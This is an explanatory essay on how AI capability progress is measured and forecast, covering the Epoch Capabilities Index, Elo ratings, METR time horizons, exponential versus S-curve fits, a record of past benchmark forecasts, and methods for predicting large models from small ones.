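Saying that AI progress is accelerating means claiming that a later gap in capability is larger than an earlier one. That requires an *interval scale*, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Finishing order in a race isn't, because the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the next runner. Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a scale that also has a true zero.

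Equal steps in percentage score don't mean equal gains in ability. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. The gain fell from 30 points to 15, so the rate of progress seems to have halved. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the gains were 1.39 and 1.56, so progress seems to have sped up slightly. The choice of scale doesn't change the order of the three models, but it does change whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down.

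Each percentage point on a benchmark represents the same number of questions, but nobody knows how much ability each extra correct answer reflects. The value of an extra point also depends on the use. A self-driving car that crashes on 1% of its trips is too dangerous to use, so nearly all of its value comes from the last percentage point, but a system that finds a working drug in 1% of its attempts could already be very valuable.

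### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The main attempt to get past single tests is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic S-curve.

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

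Suppose an older model scores 73% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and both tests' slopes at 1, a score of 73% means that a model's capability is 1 unit above the test's difficulty, so the older model's capability is 1. A score of 12% means that its capability is 2 units below the hard test's difficulty, which is therefore 3. The newer model is 1 unit above that, at 4.

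| | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Newer model | 98% (predicted) | 73% | 4 |

The older model's two scores link the tests, so the formula can predict how the newer model would do on a test it never took.

The result depends heavily on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2 and the newer model's capability at 2.5, shrinking the gap between the models from 3 units to 1.5. Scores from a third model are needed to tell which slope is right. A model that scores 88% on the easy test has a capability of 2, so it should score 27% on the hard test if the slope there is 1, and 50% if the slope is 2.

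The real calculation adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. For one version of GPT-5 mini, Epoch AI lists scores of 78% on a mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath. The index fits both scores with a single capability value of 142 by giving the two tests different difficulties.

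The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. In the paper, GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65, while on the public index Epoch AI sets it at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect whether two gaps are equal, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't.

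Google DeepMind funded the paper and several of its researchers worked on it, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

### The trend and its use in forecasting

In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166, the same as the trend line's value in the middle of that month.

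Forecasters can convert a projected capability back into scores on particular tests. In the worked example, a model with a capability of 5 should score 88% on the hard test. They can also convert it into METR's time horizon. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to its recent pace. In the 2025 paper, capability on this scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

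Individual scores are less precise than they look. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in the September data, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. At the current rate, that interval covers more than five months of progress.

The values also depend on which tests are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for popular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively, which would make the gap to closed models look smaller than it is. Developers may also cherry-pick the scores they report, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

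In November 2026, the index moved to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the main benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Tim H found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the new version is sensitive to how perfect scores are handled. An S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so a perfect score has to be counted as something slightly lower. With a slope of 1, counting it as 99% puts the model's capability 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

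Forecasters who compare values from different dates need to check that the scale is the same. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists GPT-4 at 122, but GPT-4 was at 126 in the September data. Globaia lists the current frontier at 174, which is 5 points above the September trend line's value for early December, 169. Some of that difference may come from changes to the index.

### Elo ratings

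Chatbot Arena's ratings use a different type of scale, which comes from chess. In an Elo system, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning anywhere on the scale, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Equal steps therefore have an exact meaning. The formula is the same S-curve as in the index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

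This works well for chess, where the aim is to win, but less well for AI, because a model can win consistently by a trivial margin. If two models gave equally correct answers but every voter preferred one for its slightly better formatting, the data would put no upper limit on that model's rating lead, even though most users would hardly care about the difference. The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its formula requires scores between 0% and 100%.

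### The assumed curve sets the spacing

The logistic curve in the index is a convention, and other S-curves would space the models differently. Suppose three models released a year apart score 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark. The table shows their capabilities under three assumed curves, each with its own unit.

| Assumed curve | Capabilities | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0, 2.0, 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
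| Normal | 0, 1.2, 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 0, 2.5, 15.9 | 2.5 | 13.4 |

Progress is almost steady under the logistic curve, slows by a quarter under the normal curve, and speeds up fivefold under the Cauchy curve. The Cauchy curve is an extreme choice, but the normal curve is a standard alternative to the logistic.

The choice of curve matters less when many tests overlap, because the curves differ mainly near 0% and 100%, and most models score somewhere in the middle on at least one benchmark. The index also looks much the same if each model's value is replaced by its rank, which removes all information about spacing. The ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values.

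That is reassuring about the broad trend, but it is weak evidence about acceleration, because a line that doubles its slope halfway along still has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line. Ranks have a separate problem, which is that they rise faster whenever developers release more models.

More data can't fully solve the problem, because the fit assumes that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, a statistician could stretch the top half of the capability scale, redraw each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The data would then determine only the order of the models. Psychologists can avoid assuming a particular curve by using Mokken scaling, which requires only that success rises with ability and ranks people without measuring the distances between them.

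IQ scores have the same weakness. Test designers traditionally convert people's ranks into scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal by convention, and nobody has measured whether they represent equal differences in intelligence.

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. The equation supports only the narrower claim that, on any one benchmark, each 10-point gain should multiply the odds of success by the same factor. That factor is larger on benchmarks with steeper slopes.

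### Did progress speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

This problem matters most for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the frontier of the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also puts the break in April 2024 and estimates the acceleration at 1.95 times, just under the paper's threshold of 2. In simulations with perfectly steady progress, the paper's method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

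The tests were changing at about the same time. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. This was hardly a coincidence, since benchmark designers look for tasks that separate the best current models. This change in the tests could have produced an apparent acceleration in two ways.

Adding reasoning tests to an index changes what it measures as general capability. A model that is unusually good at reasoning then scores higher, even if its other skills improve at the old rate. A single number may also have become a poorer summary of capability when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models after reasoning models arrived. These figures are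 very tentative because the samples are so small.

The other possibility is that the fit underestimates how steep the slopes of newer benchmarks are, so that part of their sensitivity is counted as progress. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards already have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the index, or about 2 times without the penalty that the fitting procedure places on extreme values. In the worked example, using a slope of 1 when the true slope was 2 doubled the gap between the two models. That is about the size of the disputed acceleration, so the effect could be large enough to explain it, but the example doesn't show that this happened.

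Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the finding on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index built from individual questions, and an index based on the programming test WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight types of curve to the early data and compared how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. This result held when the researchers corrected for more frequent releases. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line did best.

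These checks are less independent than they seem. The mathematics index combines an older test with newer, harder ones. METR's time horizon similarly combines short, single-step tasks with longer ones that require many steps in a row. Success on the longer tasks can be much more sensitive to the error rate per step. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where the single-step tasks run out. All three measures could therefore have accelerated for the same reason.

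WeirdML is a single test throughout, so its steady progress is what one would expect if changing tests caused the acceleration elsewhere. But Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers' recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of slope.

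Fixed tests show that at least part of the jump was real. On AIME 2025, o1 scored 70 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier. Both models took the same test, so new benchmarks can't explain the gap. It is still unclear whether AI progress sped up more generally, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. A convincing test would need to cover a wide range of skills and difficulties and use the same tasks for models from before and after September 2024, and few existing benchmarks come close to doing this.

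### Hours or index points?

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line while METR's time horizon rises exponentially, but the two mostly show the same progress on different scales. METR's equation has the same form as the index's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's capability and the logarithm of the task's length as the task's difficulty. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. If a model that solves 50% of the tasks has a horizon of one hour, models that solve 56% and 62% would have horizons of about two and four hours.

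Treating equal differences in time horizon as equal gains in capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so the upgrade would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same upgrade added 5 points, about a fifth of the 24-point rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but any upgrade that more than doubles the horizon leads to the same conclusion.

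Measuring capability in hours still makes some economic sense, because employers pay for work by the hour and a model that can complete tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. But the time people need for a task isn't proportional to their skill. The maintainers of METR's code worked many times faster on it than contractors did, but few would call them many times as capable. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, steady gains in AI ability would make the time horizon grow exponentially. The doubling would be real, but it would partly reflect how the time people need rises with difficulty.

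### Which forecasts need equal steps?

Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. Thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability, but many useful forecasts don't need one.

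| Question | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| Will next year's best model beat this year's? | Order |
| When will a model score 90% on a given test? | A regular past trend on that test |
| When will the time horizon reach one month? | A regular past trend in measured horizons |
| Is capability growing faster than it was two years ago? | Equal steps |
| Does each tenfold increase in compute add less capability than the last? | Equal steps |
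| When will AI be twice as capable as today? | Equal steps and a true zero |

The ranking of models stays the same under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. It can still depend on which tests are used. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but not in software engineering.

The rough sizes of gains are also fairly robust to mild changes of scale. The index rose about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so no modest adjustment to the scale would make the second gain larger than the first. Switching from index points to hours changes the scale much more and can reverse such comparisons, as the two versions of Opus show.

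To forecast when a score or a time horizon will reach a certain level, forecasters need a scale on which the past trend has been regular enough to extend. Equal steps on that scale don't have to mean equal gains in capability. Forecasters can check whether the trend is regular enough by holding back recent results and trying to predict them from earlier ones. A log-odds scale may be better than percentages for forecasting, even if neither measures capability in equal units.

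Claims of acceleration are better supported when several reasonable scales show it on an unchanged set of tests. A rise from 20% to 30% to 60% is an acceleration in both percentage points (gains of 10, then 30) and log-odds (gains of 0.54, then 1.25). For the rise from 50% to 80% to 95%, the two scales give opposite results, so we can't tell from those scores alone whether capability grew faster or slower.

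## How well have extrapolated benchmark trends predicted what came next?

Forecasters can extend the same regular trend along an exponential or an S-curve, and the data hardly favour either until growth starts to slow. The most aggressive published forecasts for 2025 were too high, while those that extended the long-run pace into 2026 were too low.

### Three measurements and three futures

Suppose three equally spaced measurements put the best model's time horizon at 1 hour, 2 hours and close to 4 hours. If the third is exactly 4 hours, the horizon has doubled twice and an exponential fits all three points perfectly. If the third is h hours, slightly below 4, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4 / (4 − h) hours fits them perfectly instead. The table extends each curve to five and eight intervals after the first measurement.

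| Third measurement | Ceiling | After five intervals | After eight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 hours | 40 hours | 19 hours | 36 hours |
| 3.99 hours | 400 hours | 30 hours | 158 hours |
| 4 hours | None | 32 hours | 256 hours |

Lowering one measurement by about 2% cuts the fitted curve's ceiling tenfold. Nobody can measure a time horizon nearly that precisely. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its chart, partly because small differences in early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". More data points reduce this sensitivity, but it persists until growth has visibly slowed.

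Forecasters know roughly where the ceiling is for percentage scores, so the dispute over exponentials and S-curves has centred on METR's chart.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits a single logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and puts its turning point at 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had tried the same type of curve a year earlier and found a turning point far in the future.

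Part of the difference probably comes from how each fit measures error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. The S-curve fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts as much as a 100% error on a 12-minute one, and the newest few models determine the shape of the curve.

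A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. Grok 4, which xAI released a month after the estimated turning point, had a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, a running discussion of METR's results. That horizon implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level when the paper came out. METR added the model to its results on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, but the paper, dated 9 February 2026, uses data only up to the previous record. Opus 4.6 followed that month with an estimate of 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was well above the implied ceiling. Cotra cites evidence that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

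The paper also has a more elaborate model, which has held up better. It treats a model's horizon h as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model, and r is the contribution of training in step-by-step reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both b and r follow S-curves, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fitted model, the turning point is November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model implies that reasoning became the main source of progress just as base models levelled off, so overall progress kept looking exponential. The projection stays close to METR's until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough adds another factor.

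At METR's original pace, the horizon would have been about eight hours in July 2026. r can at most double after its turning point, so the two-part model allows a final horizon of perhaps 16 hours if the base ability had nearly levelled off by then. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. Barry considered a reduction of up to 60% plausible for Opus 4.6, and the same reduction would bring Astra's horizon down to 16 hours. The two-part model therefore fits the data only if the newest measurements are inflated by about the largest plausible amount.

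Its assumption that abilities multiply also makes METR's recent trend harder to explain. The paper proves a result for a simplified version that multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Each curve contributes steady exponential growth until its turning point and almost none afterwards, so the growth rate of the product falls each time one levels off. The line should therefore bend downwards on a logarithmic chart, but METR's has bent upwards since 2024. The fitted model can produce an upward bend when reasoning first arrives, but sustaining it would require new components to arrive faster than the old ones level off.

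The paper acknowledges most of this. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and presents the plateau as an alternative worth considering. Its best point is that the exponential forecast may depend on the next breakthrough arriving on time.

### When does a trend end?

Scott Alexander replied in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points out that knowing this isn't enough to predict when. UN forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to level off in countries where they went on falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would slow, and it didn't. His top example of the same mistake is the Pennsylvania paper.

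Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. The speed record for aircraft levelled off at about 3,500 km/h after three or four generations of engine, and a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last one. When nobody understands the process, he uses *Lindy's law*, which says that a trend will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

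The reasoning is that we have no cause to think we are looking at the trend near its very beginning or its very end. If the present is equally likely to be any point in the trend's life, and the trend has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within another x years is

x / (a + x).

Alexander counts from 2019, so the trend is seven years old (a = 7). That gives it a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

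That number depends on when the trend began. Someone who wants to know whether the faster pace since 2024 will continue would set *a* to about 2, and the formula then gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's law also can't show that a particular trend is unlikely to end soon, and Alexander picked his examples because their forecasts of a plateau had been wrong. Still, he is right that someone who predicts a plateau by a given date needs a reason for the date. A fitted S-curve doesn't provide one until the slowdown is visible in the data.

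Some forecasters instead expect the curve to rise faster than an exponential. Cotra suggests this could happen because several people can usually share the work of a month-long software project, even though they can't share a short task like debugging a failing test. If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of almost any size, and its time horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

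METR's definition of a task limits the effect. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could easily work on them separately. In *Jacob Hilton's shortform*, Hilton considers it unreasonable to give even a 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit of METR's data. As with the S-curve, the argument for a faster-than-exponential trend has to rest on something other than the fit.

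### The forecasts and what happened

A forecast can be checked only if it gives a number and a date. The oldest forecasts in the table date from August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast results on three tests of AI agents. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress, appeared in April 2025, and tdko compared two of its projections with the results. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, the general public and people with excellent forecasting records to make predictions about METR's benchmark (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

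| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Professional forecasters | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Professional forecasters | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | 85% | 74.9% | Too high |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | *AI 2027*, simplified faster-than-exponential curve | 4 hours | At most 1.5 hours | Too high |
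| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026, best scaffolds | Pimpale and colleagues, from dates and Arena ratings | 87% | About 81% | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026, simple scaffold | Same | 54% | Probably above 60% | Probably too low |
| Cybench, January 2026 | Same | 55% (simple) or 66% (best) | Faster progress than a separate survey predicted | Possibly too low |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | Same | 0.73 | Not settled | Unclear |
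| 50% time horizon, ceiling | Single S-curve | About 3.5 hours | 12 hours by February 2026 | Far too low |
| 50% time horizon, September 2026 | Seven-month doubling, starting from o3 | 10 hours | About 40 hours | Too low |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September | Too low |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours by September | Still open |
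| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May, perhaps 7 to 10 by September | Too low |

#### MATH and MMLU

The best score on MATH was about 7% in 2021. Steinhardt's forecasters expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold, to about 50%. Google's Minerva, a model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, set that record by taking a majority vote over many attempts at each question. It scored 33.6% with one attempt per question, so voting accounts for less than half of the forecast error. The same forecasters were much more accurate on MMLU, where scores were already in the middle of the range.

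#### SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench

To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of leading models over time, and an S-curve to the relationship between a model's rating and its score. As an invented example, suppose the best rating rises by 8 points a month and every 50 points double the odds of solving a task. After a year, the rating is 96 points higher and the odds are 3.8 times as large, so a score of 62% becomes 86%.

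Before using this method, they tested six options on 38 older models. They fitted each option to the earliest models, predicted the next group, added that group to the data, and repeated. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, for the models that set records.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
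| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Pooled score from several benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The pooled score is the first *principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models. It gave the smallest errors, but the researchers chose Arena ratings for the real forecast because nearly every leading model had one. They used release dates because most developers no longer publish their training compute. Some of the test periods were only two months long and contained few record-setting models, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 is weak evidence of a real difference, and the test provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts several years ahead.

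The forecast for the best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high, within the error the back-test would suggest. The researchers had worried that it would be too low, because they hadn't allowed for the extra compute that reasoning models use. The S-curve assumed a ceiling of 100%, but OpenAI later found faults in 16.4% of the test's tasks. Lowering the ceiling to match would have given a forecast of 73%, which is 8 points too low.

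They also forecast that the record would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was 80.9% in February 2026 and 97.0% in September 2026, so the central date was off by at most six months.

The forecast for a simple scaffold is harder to check because few people ran the newest models in exactly that set-up. The small model GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% in Epoch AI's set-up, so the forecast of 54% was probably too low for the best model. The two forecasts were 33 points apart, more than five times the error in the higher one, so a forecast needs to specify which scaffold it assumes.

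The evidence on forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, is only indirect. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reports on a survey of forecasts for 2025, found that Cybench scores rose faster than the survey's combined prediction. Members of the project's team overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and on RE-Bench's machine-learning tasks. These results don't show whether the forecast of 0.73 for RE-Bench, where an expert scores 1, was accurate, because that forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of each model.

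#### Too fast in 2025

*AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The record was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% when GPT-5 appeared, so it rose by about half the predicted amount. The record was still below 85% in February 2026, which makes the forecast at least five months early.

The scenario's chart of time horizons was also too optimistic. Its faster-than-exponential line reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026. A co-author of the scenario replied to tdko that the line was a simplified version of the original model, and that GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict that model's central path to superhuman coding in March 2027. He agreed that it was reasonable to judge the team by the published line, and thought overall progress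 was slower than the scenario had described.

Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that might have raised the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that the year had not brought any very large jumps.

#### Too slow in 2026

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat its author's expectations by a wide margin, and that Opus 4.6 did so again.

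On 14 January 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central estimate to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued, and gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had made her forecast look much too conservative, and she guessed over 100 hours instead.

That revision may be slightly too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings. At the latest reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a frontier of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach 100 around the start of February 2027. But a higher record that METR hasn't measured could easily make up a difference of a few weeks.

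The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were also too cautious. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, the pace METR originally measured, but the recent pace was about twice as fast. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median prediction was 3.5 hours among the best forecasters and 3 hours among the public, so forecasting skill made little difference here.

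The median expert also gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, and the best forecasters gave 2028. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. AI may therefore have reached the eight-hour mark within months of the survey.

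### Predicting large models from small ones

Before an expensive training run, developers can also forecast the large model's results by training a series of much smaller models in the same way and extrapolating. This forecast is based on training compute, which the developer knows and controls, while a forecast by date requires guessing how much compute and how many new ideas will go into future models.

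David Owen tested such extrapolation in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using published results from 11 families of models. He fitted an S-curve to benchmark scores against the logarithm of training compute. Raw compute can be misleading, because developers often train a small model on extra data so that they have a capable model that is cheaper to run. Owen therefore converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would have produced the same error in predicting text.

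"How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?" (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores to models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Models can go from failing a task to solving it over a narrow range of compute, but these jumps happen at different points for different tasks, so the combined score follows a smoother curve.

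#### When the small models score near zero

The method often fails on hard benchmarks, where the small models answer so few questions correctly that luck on a handful of them determines the forecast. Suppose two small models take a 1,000-question test, and the second was trained with ten times as much compute as the first. If they get 1 and 7 questions right, an S-curve through those scores gives 71% for a model trained with 1,000 times the compute of the second. If they get 3 and 6 right, it gives 5%.

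Extrapolations from real models' scores have also been badly wrong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted a standard S-curve to the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The curve predicted almost 100% on AIME for the largest model, which scored 12%. The direction of the error also depended on which models were used for the fit. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, a curve fitted to the three smallest models in a series called Delphi predicted scores that were too high for the larger models. A curve fitted to more of the small models predicted a score 13 points below the largest model's 25.9%.

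*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of such benchmark forecasts extrapolate reliably.

#### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid the problem by making the benchmark easier. They give the model part of a correct solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some words hidden, and vary how much they reveal. Small models then score well above zero. On GSM8K, the Delphi models scored close to the noise floor until their training compute reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, nearly all of them scored above 7%.

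The method works because hints and compute have similar effects. In the middle of the range, the fitted law is roughly

log-odds of success = β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are constants. The full version also has a floor and a ceiling.

A forecaster can measure the effect of compute on scores with hints, where differences between models are easier to see, and use it to predict scores without hints. Suppose a small model scores 1% without help and 30% when given half the solution, and a model with ten times the compute scores 50% with the same hint. The larger model's log-odds are 0.85 higher. If every tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by that amount, with or without hints, a model with 1,000 times the small model's compute should score about 11% without hints.

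Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The forecast combining the two kinds of hint was more accurate than the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the Qwen2.5 example, the error fell from 88 points to 3.

A third kind of hint lets a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With this method, the researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with 1,000 times as much compute, and they came within 3 points. The average error was 3.3 points when they averaged several small training runs at each size, but 10.2 points when they used only one.

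The main comparison leaves out cases in which every small model already scored above zero. Those cases give a standard curve more usable scores to fit, so the comparison shows the standard method under difficult conditions. Delphi was also the only one of the five model families built specifically as a scaling series. Using hints requires a worked solution to every problem, and the most accurate version also requires a model that is already better at the test. Neither is likely to exist for the research problems on which people most want to forecast performance.

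Proxy metrics are another solution. Patel and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each next piece of text in an expert's solution, with extra weight on informative places such as rare words. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still get steadily better at predicting the next step. These measures follow smooth curves during training, and using them roughly halved the error in predicting benchmark accuracy for a model trained with 18 times as much compute.

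The same measures can help choose between existing models. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, their rankings of 18 models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for the usual measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text.

These methods suit a developer that plans to scale up a known recipe. They would not have predicted Minerva's jump on MATH or the arrival of reasoning models, because those involved changes to the recipe. Outsiders also usually lack the small models and compute figures these methods need.

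### Which forecasts did well?

Forecasts were most accurate when the starting score was in the middle of the range. The clearest comparison is between MATH and MMLU, because the same people forecast both at the same time. Their forecasts were off by 38 points on MATH, where scores started near zero, and by 10 points on MMLU, where they started closer to the middle. Predictions from small models also failed when those models scored near zero.

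Pooling scores also made forecasts more accurate. Owen's error was a third as large for a pooled score as for single tasks, and the pooled score performed best in the back-test by Pimpale and colleagues. However, a pooled forecast is less informative about any particular skill.

Forecasting over a short range helped but did not guarantee accuracy. *AI 2027* forecast SWE-bench Verified scores less than five months ahead and missed by 10 points, because it predicted a sharp break from the recent trend. Pimpale and colleagues forecast about a year ahead, followed the trend, and missed by 6 points.

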